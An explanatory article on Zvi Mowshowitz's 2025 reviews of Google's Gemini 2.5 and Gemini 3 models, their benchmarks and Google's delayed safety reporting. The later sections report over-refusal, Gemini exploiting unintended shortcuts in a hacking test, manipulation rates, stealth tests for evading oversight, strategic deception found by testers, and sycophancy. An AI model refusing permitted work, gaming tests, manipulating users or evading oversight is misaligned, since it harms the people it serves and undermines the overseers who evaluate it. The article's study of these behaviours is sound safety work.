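# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in 2025

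## Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025: a strong model without a safety report

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter covers artificial intelligence. Every week he publishes a long, numbered roundup of AI news, and he reviews important new models in separate posts. In the spring of 2025, Nathan Labenz introduced him as a "fellow AI obsessive" on *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of Labenz's AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. It was Zvi's ninth appearance, a record for the show.

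When Zvi reviews a model, he draws on the developer's claims, independent benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of tasks used to compare models), a large thread of user reactions and his own experience with the model. He rarely does this on release day. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, he wrote in *AI #120* that he would wait for more information, as he usually did.

Developers usually publish a model card with a new model, which briefly describes the model, its testing and its known limits. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, which are usually longer and include safety test results. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI reported that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

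The software developer Simon Willison logged several of Google's 2025 releases on his blog, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05* and a note on Deep Think.

- 25 March: Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental
- 6 May: a second version of Gemini 2.5 Pro
- May: the I/O conference, with the video generator Veo 3
- 5 June: a third version of Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 17 June: the final version, with a technical report
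- 1 August: Deep Think, for subscribers to Google's Ultra plan
- August: Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds
- November: Gemini 3 Pro, with a model card on the same day

### The review

Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's most intelligent model and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Kavukcuoglu is chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in text before answering, and it could take in a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once.

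Zvi agreed with most of this. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* (SoTA means "state of the art"), he told readers to use Gemini when they mainly wanted reasoning or raw intelligence. He recommended Anthropic's Claude, which had just gained web search, for conversation, flexibility, and coding that was not especially tricky, and OpenAI's GPT-4o for images. He still counted Gemini among the "Fun Police", saying it censored too much, was neither friendly nor engaging, and would not take a stand. Google conceded part of this three weeks later. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations and acknowledged that refusals could still sound "preachy".

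Google's own scores fit Zvi's division of labour fairly well. These are percentages for a single attempt, each set against the best rival in the company's comparison:

| Benchmark | Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 84.0 | 80.2 (Grok 3) |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 86.5 (o3-mini) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 18.8 | 14.0 (o3-mini, text questions only) |
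| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 63.8 | 70.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing code | 70.4 | 74.1 (o3-mini) |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 52.9 | 62.5 (GPT-4.5) |

Gemini led by "meaningful margins" on Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser degree, in science. Its lead in mathematics was a fifth of a point, and it trailed on three of the six tests. The software-repair scores are only roughly comparable because each company ran that test with its own supporting software. Zvi warned that one always has to watch out for selection in the official numbers, and added that Claude 3.7 "really is a monster for coding".

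He then turned to results that Google had not chosen. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Gemini led the main ranking by 40 Elo points, which implies an expected win rate of about 56 percent against the runner-up. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* that a new leader is normally barely ahead, and that this was the second-biggest jump in the leaderboard's history. The lead had narrowed to 31 points by the time deeplearning.ai published *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, with Gemini at 1437 and a newer GPT-4o at 1406.

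Zvi put little trust in Arena as a measure of quality. He thought its voters underrated Claude, and in April he told readers they definitely shouldn't treat it as the one true test. In March he found Gemini's lead striking mainly because the model had won it despite its scolding. On WebDev Arena, the equivalent for web programming, Gemini came second, well behind Claude 3.7.

Gemini took first place on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code. Its failure rate was 9 percent, against 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, although both models wrote programs with a median length of 320 lines. Zvi thought Claude was the better coder for most purposes, but it was apparently more erratic, at least on this kind of problem. Gemini did less well on an extended version of the *New York Times* Connections word puzzle, where it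 scored 54.1, behind three of OpenAI's reasoning models, the best of which reached 82.3. Zvi called the score excellent after adjusting for speed and cost, which is fair when judging value for money but not raw intelligence. On a creative-writing benchmark by the same tester, Gemini was mediocre.

Most of the post consists of user reactions, which were the most positive Zvi had seen in such a thread. He gave particular weight to people who said Gemini had done a task that no earlier model could. One programmer had asked for a fix to some floating-point code. OpenAI's o3-mini-high treated his tests as correct, while Gemini checked them against the relevant technical standard and flagged the tests themselves as wrong. Another user gave it about fifty pages of rough notes on strategy and got back a structured framework that he doubted he could have improved on. Some of the praise also mentioned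 errors. On an abstract algebra theorem, Gemini followed exactly the right path through the eighth lemma, then stated a false ninth lemma and made up a proof of it.

Zvi also quoted the reviews he called poor, remarking that things had to be going well if these counted as poor. One user found the model only a little smarter than its predecessor. Another got a story in which a luxury watchmaker needed to consult its "astrophysicist consultants", and when the user challenged this, the reply insisted that watchmakers employ them. A third asked for a paragraph about Santa Claus without the letter "e", a task models had managed since o3-mini, and Gemini's paragraph included one.

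The thread is decent evidence that the model did new things for some users, but poor evidence of how often. Zvi wrote that he had done very little selecting, and the mix of comments, one of which appears twice, supports him. But the respondents were self-selected. They followed an AI newsletter writer and tried new models within days, and each judged the model on a private task that nobody else could check. Zvi also pointed to a bias in the other direction, since many of them had written custom instructions for Claude and ChatGPT but not yet for Gemini.

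Zvi closed by arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that AI improvements would continue and that Google could compete at the top. Before the release, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and the costs of OpenAI's o3 had made it more plausible to him that progress was stalling. He considered Claude 3.7 remarkable but not that big a leap, and Google had seemed able to make good small models while struggling with large ones.

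The size of the jump and the reports of first-time successes support that conclusion better than first place on a leaderboard, which a company could take even if progress had plateaued. Lambert came to a similar view because new models were taking the lead on all sorts of tests every few weeks, and he thought so many laboratories could keep this up only if progress was not very hard to find. In April Zvi discussed a dissenting view from the founder of a computer security start-up, who had found little practical gain in any model since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whatever the benchmarks showed. Zvi agreed that this was true for some classes of task, at least until Gemini 2.5, which the founder had not yet tried.

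### The missing model card

Google released the model without a model card. Shakeel Hashim, in the newsletter Transformer, noted that the announcement never used the word "safety". He called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and accused Google of breaking its promises to governments.

Zvi was also "highly disappointed". He wrote that Google had shared very little about Gemini 2.0 and had now done the same with a model that far more clearly advanced the state of the art. He quoted an exchange between two AI policy commentators, Peter Wildeford, who thought the silence was a bad norm but not yet a concern, and Thomas Woodside, who found it concerning already. Woodside said Anthropic was measuring a 2.1-fold "uplift" on its biology tests (how much a model's help improves people's performance) and regarded anything under 2.8-fold as an acceptable risk. If Google had a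 similar limit, its new model might already be over it, and nobody outside the company could tell. Zvi sided with Woodside, then corrected himself to say that he did not know whether there was a problem now, and that not knowing was itself the problem.

This complaint holds even if the model was not dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was advertising a model that beat theirs on many tests. Anyone outside Google who believed all three companies had reason to want Google's safety test results, which it had not published.

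Zvi attributed the missing safety report to "operational incompetence" rather than an attempt to hide something. He thought Google was reluctant to share information about any of its products, and he cited its marketing as evidence. Nothing in the Gemini app indicated to non-subscribers that a better model existed, and users who opened the app saw a pop-up about some other feature. In that week's roundup, he complained that Google had released the best model in the world and almost no one had noticed.

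Google first responded on 2 April, when a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The report had still not appeared when *Fortune* ran the story a week later. According to Woodside, Google justified the delay by pointing to the word "experimental" in the model's name.

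That defence is weak. Paying subscribers could choose the model in the Gemini app from the first day, and Google soon opened it to free users. Three days after the launch, in Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, called it one of the best models in the industry. A company can reasonably hold back documents for a small trial, but this was a wide release labelled as a trial. Zvi noted the label in his review but still called the release "rather widespread". When Google announced prices for developers in early April, he thought them highly reasonable and told the company that it owed everyone a model card.

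Google dated its model card 16 April, three weeks after the launch. The card outlines the model's architecture, describes its training data in very general terms, and covers its benchmark scores in more detail. The safety results fill one small table of automated tests, which reports changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as 3.6 percent fewer content policy violations in text. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for checking its strongest models for severe risks, among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results from them. It promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a technical report after the final release.

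Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that he considered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before release, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until every Google user had the model. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

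Zvi seems to have missed the card. About a week after it was published, he wrote in his roundup that Google's failure to publish one was "increasingly egregious" and told the company to stop pretending that the experimental label excused it. His larger complaint still stood, since the card did not contain what he had wanted to know. He also criticised OpenAI, on 16 April itself, for releasing GPT-4.1 without saying anything about safety. He wrote that he assumed the risk was small but did not know.

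An updated version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had made the missing results public by 9 May. The March model had reached none of the capability levels that Google treats as dangerous without extra protections, but it had set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks. Google was preparing a response that included more frequent testing. The results were a mildly reassuring answer to Zvi's question, except for the cyberattack warning, which outsiders would have liked to know about some six weeks earlier. The update also shows how unreliable the April table was. After Google revised its automated tests, the same model's improvement in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 percent to 4.3 percent, while its improvement on text violations nearly doubled.

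Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June. *Fortune* later said it came out in late June, months after the full release, but Willison, in *Gemini 2.5*, recorded that the report and the final version of the model came out together. By releasing them together, Google did what it had promised in April.

That sequence makes "operational incompetence" a less convincing explanation than it was in March. Google stated on the first page of the card that it publishes one technical report per model family, once the family is generally available. Under that rule, it could release its best model to the public almost three months before the full report was due, without anyone making a mistake. Zvi may still have been right that there was no malice, but the remedy would be different, because better organisation doesn't help if the rule is working as intended.

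### The Seoul commitments

The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". They based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Nolan (2025) reported both the letter and the reply in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

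Three passages in the commitments are relevant. In the first, which Transformer had quoted in March, companies promise to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. At launch, Google reported little beyond capabilities. The April card added limitations and intended uses, so Google met most of this commitment three weeks late.

In the second, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Nolan and Kahn quoted the exception in full. It reasonably covers things like test questions on biological weapons, but it could hardly have covered a statement of which danger levels the model had reached. Google published such a statement in May, which suggests that it never considered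 the information too sensitive to release.

Under the third passage, companies are to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. In April, Google would not tell *Fortune* whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the May card, it mentioned external testers without naming them. Google did not say that the British institute had tested the model until its reply to the lawmakers.

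Most of the disagreement arises because none of these passages sets a deadline. Google could maintain that it kept its word because it eventually published. The critics read the commitments as tied to release, which is the natural reading if their purpose is to let people judge a model before millions use it. An older promise helps the critics somewhat, although, as quoted, it set no date either. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports for all significant public releases more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and Transformer pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in that class by Google's own boasts. Those reports were supposed to cover dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but the April card had results for neither.

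Given the wording, an outright violation is hard to prove, but Google clearly left the public uninformed during the weeks that mattered most. The lawmakers appear to have seen this gap. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release. They also asked it to name every agency and independent group that tests a model and to give the exact dates. Google's statement named the British institute, referred to "other third-party testers", and gave no dates.

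## Google I/O, Veo 3 and Genie 3, May to August 2025

In March, Zvi had complained that Google released the best model in the world and almost no one noticed. Google had plenty of attention on 20 May, when it announced 100 things at I/O, its annual developer conference. Two days later, Zvi (2025) wrote in *AI #117* that Google had "announced all the things", but he named the roundup after OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io, Jony Ive's device company.

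These were the main announcements:

- Veo 3, a video generator that also produces sound and speech
- Flow, a filmmaking tool that uses Veo 3 and the image generator Imagen 4
- Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Project Mariner, an agent that carries out tasks on websites
- Jules, an agent that works on software
- AI Mode, a new tab in Google search
- AI Ultra, a subscription with the highest level of access to all this

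AI Ultra cost $249.99 a month and was at first available only in the United States. Deep Think, one of the plan's selling points, hadn't launched yet, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in *Google I/O 2025* (Tsai, 2025).

Google (2025) presented the event as the moment its research became products. This was plainly true of Project Astra, an experimental assistant that could see through a phone's camera and was now part of Gemini Live. Every Android user already had it, and iPhone users began to get it that day. Project Mariner was also to become a product, called "Agent Mode".

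Publicity alone wouldn't help people work out which product they wanted. Platformer complained in *At Google I/O, everything is changing and normal and scary and chill* that the products overlapped and that their names bore no relation to what they did. Someone who wanted to search with AI could use the AI Overviews in ordinary results, the new AI Mode tab or the separate Gemini app, and Google took pains to explain how these differed. Google also now had both Deep Research and Deep Think. Zvi had made a similar complaint about the Gemini app in March.

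### Veo 3

About a week after Google I/O, Zvi wrote a separate post about Veo 3, *Fun With Veo 3 and Media Generation*. He wrote that no AI video had interested him before as more than a curiosity, but that he now had two he thought were good.

The first was *Prompt Theory*, in which the characters confront the idea that they exist only because someone typed a prompt. Zvi called it the "first legitimately good AI-generated video I've seen" and thought its form and function matched perfectly. The second told its story in clips of up to eight seconds, the most Veo 3 could generate at once. He concluded that a good AI video needed a great script and storytelling that suited the tool. He expected something like a new TikTok, but with a higher barrier to entry.

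Two videos are a small sample, and *Prompt Theory* is an easy test because a face or voice that seems slightly off helps the joke in a film about artificial people. Zvi seems to have been aware of this. He asked what it implied about the medium that these were the first successes, and called the results so far "a few good meta things", though he expected the range to widen soon. He also predicted that someone would make a video about AI actors and their existential situation, with the twist that the actors are human.

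Sound made the biggest difference for Mowshowitz. He thought Veo 3 was "definitely 'there'" for clips of up to eight seconds, except that it still needed finer control and editing tools. He had not yet seen anyone extend an eight-second clip to sixteen seconds, but he thought this was only a few months away and that the same step could then be repeated to make videos of any length.

Zvi put the price of Veo 3 at $21 a minute for silent video and $45 with sound, so an eight-second clip with sound cost $6 and might not be what the user wanted. He agreed with Near Cyan, a commentator on X, that this was too much for casual fun once the free credits ran out. For serious work, however, he suggested that a good two-hour film for $10,000 would obviously be great, assuming about half the footage was usable.

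His arithmetic is correct, since four hours of footage would cost $10,800. Making the result "good" is harder. Two hours requires 900 eight-second clips, and nobody had yet shown that the characters, voices and rooms could be kept consistent across them.

He had less patience with developers who called OpenAI's image model "insanely expensive" at $0.17 a picture, one of whom had spent $15 on testing. Zvi told them to compare the price with the old cost of commissioning a picture, and saw "a huge bug in our understanding of value". That answer is fair for a game developer who needs forty pictures, but less so for someone whose users generate thousands for free. Zvi allowed for this, saying developers who couldn't charge might want to switch the feature off or use something cheaper.

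Near Cyan expected most of the heavy use to come from people churning out short YouTube videos for money. Near also thought this was the first time the maker of a leading generative model owned the platform where much of its output would end up. Google owns YouTube, so it could gain both when people made the videos and when others watched them.

Zvi was unsure whether this would be good for culture. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, predicted that art made for the mass market and art made for its own sake would grow further apart, and that both would get better. Zvi added a third category, content so personal that it has an audience of one, and expected another split between artists who embraced AI and those who deliberately avoided it. He worried that people would have even less culture in common, and that creative people might have too little incentive even if their costs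 fell.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected to the idea that nobody is worse off because nobody has to watch. He argued that the same could be said of ChatGPT-style prose, which has obviously made things worse in many places. He also asked what would happen to writing when young people learned to write like ChatGPT instead of like themselves. Krier accepted that there would be downsides but doubted that the sameness would last. He argued that readers already found such prose boring, which should give other styles an advantage, and that anyone who disliked Spotify's recommendations could find music in many other ways.

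Zvi granted that people could do this but doubted that many would. On Netflix, he thought, the order in which the company lists its films probably determines most of what people watch. I find this the more convincing side of the argument, because

Krier's remedies all depend on viewers making an effort, which a feed doesn't require. They also fit badly with Near Cyan's point about YouTube. Zvi complained that recommendation systems serve the platform rather than the viewer, and YouTube's owner was also selling the video generator. He still wrote that people were "definitely better off at least for now", although those who scroll TikTok or Instagram would have trouble avoiding the bad material without good AI filters.

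The post is about entertainment and does not discuss deepfakes, which Zvi usually covers in the "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" section of his weekly roundup.

His high opinion of the technology has held up. A year later, Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026) described Veo 3 as "miles ahead of anything else at the time".

### Genie 3

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, an interactive world model, on 5 August. It generates a scene while someone moves around in it, whereas Veo 3 produces a finished clip. The user describes a place in words, and the model generates a first view of it. The model then generates 24 frames a second, each based on the previous frames and the keys the user presses to walk or turn.

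A conventional video game stores a map of its world, so a house is still there when the player comes back. Genie 3 instead has to make the house match what it generated earlier. Google said it could do this for a few minutes at 720p, with a visual memory of about a minute. It was not yet a product in August, when only a small group of academics and creators could try it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro over the summer

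Google also kept improving Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zvi had reviewed in March, when he advised using Gemini for reasoning and Claude for coding that wasn't especially tricky. The 6 May update targeted coding. Willison noted that it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top of WebDev Arena, where Gemini had been well behind in March. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the world-leading model on both that leaderboard and the main Arena ranking.

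Anthropic released Claude 4 two days later, so Google had compared its model with one about to be replaced. The June update is therefore the better test. According to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*, the new version gained 24 points on the main ranking, reaching 1470, and 35 on WebDev Arena, reaching 1443. It kept first place on both. These modest gains imply that voters would prefer the new version to the old one about 53 percent of the time in general use and 55 percent for web programming.

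Zvi's doubts about Arena apply here too. Gemini's first place on Aider Polyglot is stronger evidence of progress in coding, because that benchmark runs the model's programs against tests rather than relying on anyone's taste. Developers paid $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Deep Think, Google's strongest reasoning mode, was much more expensive, requiring an Ultra subscription at $250 a month. In March, Zvi had listed not costing $200 a month as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attractions. Axios explained that Deep Think pursues several approaches to a problem and evaluates which is the most promising. Google released it on 1 August, more than ten weeks after announcing it. *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google's description of it as a variation of the model that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.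 That model took hours over a hard problem, while the released version was faster and reached bronze level in Google's internal tests.

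## The Gemini 3 safety report, November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the model's safety results at the same time, in Google DeepMind's short *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its separate 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the spring, the public had waited more than a month for the equivalent results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zvi devoted his first post on the model, *Gemini 3*, to these documents. He found the safety report "highly frustrating to read" because it withheld key information or made it hard to understand. Many of his complaints are accurate when checked against the report, but a few are based on misreadings.

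### How the framework works

Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The third version, from September 2025, applied to Gemini 3. It covers four kinds of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research. Google treats misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a fifth, exploratory area.

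For each risk, Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and defines the minimum abilities it would need, called a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the first level for automating AI research, for example, if it could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level, to identify models that might reach the level before it next assesses the risk. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it adds protections as if the model had.

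Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no Critical Capability Level and only one alert threshold, for cyberattacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. Zvi wrote that he did not believe Gemini 3 had a frontier safety problem. He accepted Google's overall conclusion and objected mostly to the evidence for it.

### Cyberattacks

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard hacking challenges, pitched at the level of an experienced professional. It solved 11, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. A challenge counted as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 had more tools and longer attempts than its predecessors, and Google warned that the scores were not strictly comparable.

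In two of the 11 challenges, the model found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Zvi found it more troubling that Gemini had hacked the hacking test itself, and remarked that Google didn't seem to recognize this in its report. He was right, since Google discussed the shortcuts only to decide whether the two solutions should count. Its experts read the transcripts and judged that Gemini could probably have solved both challenges the intended way. Zvi overstated this judgment by writing that Google had confirmed it.

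He also accused Google of dismissing the high score by pointing to a new test "which we aren't showing you at all". This was unfair, because the report describes the test's 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages, and states that Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. But it doesn't say how far the model got, which is a serious omission. The Critical Capability Level concerns how much a model helps attackers, and Google estimates this from the savings at each stage of an attack. A model that completed most stages of every challenge would still score zero on the new test, while saving a human attacker a lot of work.

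Real attacks suggested that partial help was already valuable. Anthropic had just reported that criminals used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 percent of the tasks in a hacking operation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Zvi concluded from this and Gemini's scores that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was downplaying it. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to support because Google did report that the model had met the alert threshold, and it kept its protections in place.

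### Biological and chemical risks

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August, had set off the alert for this kind of risk. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. In September, Google revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm and less on ability alone. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the revised framework.

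Gemini 3 beat Deep Think on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a virology test, so the different outcome seems to come more from the revised threshold than from the model. Google may have had good reasons for the revision, since multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether an amateur could cause harm. Google's expert testers found that Gemini mostly saved people time and rarely gave enough detail to act on. Google also kept its protections on as a precaution.

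Zvi asked Gemini 3 about the change and agreed with the gist of its answer, "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". He thought Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. He thought this barrier might hold for now, but he saw no good plan for noticing when it started to fail.

Google cited as evidence a Panoplia Laboratories trial that compared beginners doing laboratory work with and without AI, but didn't report the results. Zvi asked, "What are we even looking at?" Google may have omitted the results because they were preliminary and belonged to an outside organisation, but this left readers unable to check evidence that Google was relying on.

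Panoplia has since renamed itself Active Site (METR, 2026). The trial's results appeared in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

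Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

This broadly supports Google's reading of the evidence, although a trial that only nine people finished can't rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't settle Zvi's worry about noticing the change in a later model.

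### Manipulation

Google had added manipulation to its framework only that September, and announced the change in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Zvi praised the company for this. Other major developers did not treat manipulation as a top-level threat, and he thought they were wrong. He was much less impressed by the tests.

Google first measured how often the model tried to manipulate people, for example by making them feel guilty or creating false urgency. Gemini 3 Pro did this more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the report gives no rates. Zvi called this "maddening and alarming" and inferred that the real numbers must be pretty bad.

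Google then tested whether manipulation worked on 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured whether people changed their views and whether they would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

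It reported the results as odds ratios, including 3.44 and 3.57 for changes in belief. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Zvi rightly objected that an odds ratio alone reveals little about how many people were affected. With a ratio of 3.5, if 5 percent of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 16 percent of the chatbot users did. If 50 percent of the readers changed their minds, about 78 percent of the chatbot users did.

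His criticism of the report's claims about statistical significance was weaker. Google wrote that both Gemini models had significantly beaten the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other. Zvi replied that the belief results "sure as hell look like they are significant". If he meant the comparison with flashcards, Google had already said that difference was significant, and he was confusing it with the comparison between models.

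If he meant the gap between the models, he had good reason to suggest that the study was too small. If Google split the 421 chatbot users evenly between the two models and about half of them changed their minds, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that the models were equally persuasive.

Zvi also got the control group wrong. He thought its members had talked with a chatbot that only helped them decide, but Google used that set-up only in simulated conversations. A related objection is still valid. The chatbot was both told to persuade and given a list of dirty tricks, so nobody could tell how much the tricks contributed.

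Google addressed several of these problems four months later. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They added a group whose chatbot had a position to promote but no instruction to manipulate, and which they told not to deceive anyone. They also published the raw counts. The table shows what percentage of people switched sides, among those who had started out against the position they were shown:

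| Topic | Flashcards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Odds ratio, last group against flashcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 | 2.10 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 | 3.44 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 | 1.42 |

The finance result happens to match one of the odds ratios that had annoyed Zvi. Here it means a large effect, a rise from 35 to 65 percent, though participants were dividing imaginary money between two invented funds. The effect was smaller in public policy, the topic closest to the November study. The explicit instruction to manipulate clearly affected switching only in health.

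Akbulut and colleagues also supplied the missing rates, for conversations about public policy. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it only had a position to promote. In simulated conversations where it was helping someone decide, the rate was 1.9 percent. These figures are rough because another AI model counted the cues. It was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set chosen to be difficult.

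Zvi's inference from Google's silence was therefore partly right. A model that manipulates in one reply out of eleven, without being asked to, is a real concern. But appeals to fear and guilt, two of its most common techniques, were associated with less success at changing people's minds, and the rate of manipulation in ordinary helpful conversation was low. The paper doesn't compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how much worse the newer model was.

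Zvi's remaining objection was that he did not expect AI persuasion to become dangerous through a short conversation with a stranger's chatbot in what the user knows is an experiment. He quoted Peter Barnett's joke about a man who is sure no AI could persuade him, but who lets one write his emails, run his schedule and advise him on life. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledged much of this limitation and suggested that future studies look at companionship and highly personalised persuasion.

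### AI research and misalignment

Zvi called AI research the most important of the risks, and here he agreed with Google, writing "I buy this." Google used five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering problems that take people several hours. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Google said Gemini 3 Pro's overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold but didn't say what the threshold was.

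Zvi noted that the model had two hours to match what a person did in eight. But it had 16 two-hour attempts, and Google used the best one on four of the five tasks. This makes the result less impressive than he suggested and gives him a little more reason to agree with Google.

Under the heading of misalignment, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of one's own circumstances, such as a limit in a settings file, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Zvi was not alarmed by the scores, but he objected to the heading. He argued that these abilities make a misaligned model more dangerous but "are not themselves misalignment", and that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe without them.

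He was clearly right about the name, but the rest is a substantive disagreement. Google argues that a model would need both abilities to do severe harm through sabotage, because people would otherwise catch it. This assumes that they would also stop it. The report contains a mild counterexample. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and Google released the model after judging that this might affect users in rare cases but was very unlikely to cause severe harm. That decision may well have been correct for Gemini 3, but with a more capable model, detection would help only if the company was willing to delay a release.

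Google also checked the model's written reasoning, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions, and found 99.98 percent of the transcripts comprehensible. Zvi replied that comprehensible reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. Google believed the reasoning was faithful on tasks the model couldn't do without it. Google also disclosed that Gemini sometimes recognised that it was being tested, but found no case of the model deliberately underperforming.

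### Zvi's verdict and the outside scores

Zvi considered Gemini 3 Pro excellent but "seriously misaligned in many ways". He meant that it pursued its training objectives too hard and told users what it expected them to approve of, at the expense of the truth. This is compatible with his view that there was no frontier safety problem, because a model can be unreliable in daily use without being able to help cause a catastrophe. Google mostly tested for catastrophic risks, so its report offers little evidence on his main complaint.

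Zvi compared Google most directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on the model card's ordinary safety tests, where he thought Google's information and presentation were "importantly worse". The card gives only changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, violations in text fell by 10.4 percentage points, while violations in response to images rose by 3.1 and unjustified refusals by 3.7. Google labelled the increases "non-egregious" after reviewing them by hand. Without the starting levels, readers can't work out the current rates, which was also the problem with the odds ratios. He also complained about the lack of reports from outside testers. Google didn't name the testers either, although British lawmakers had asked it to do so in August.

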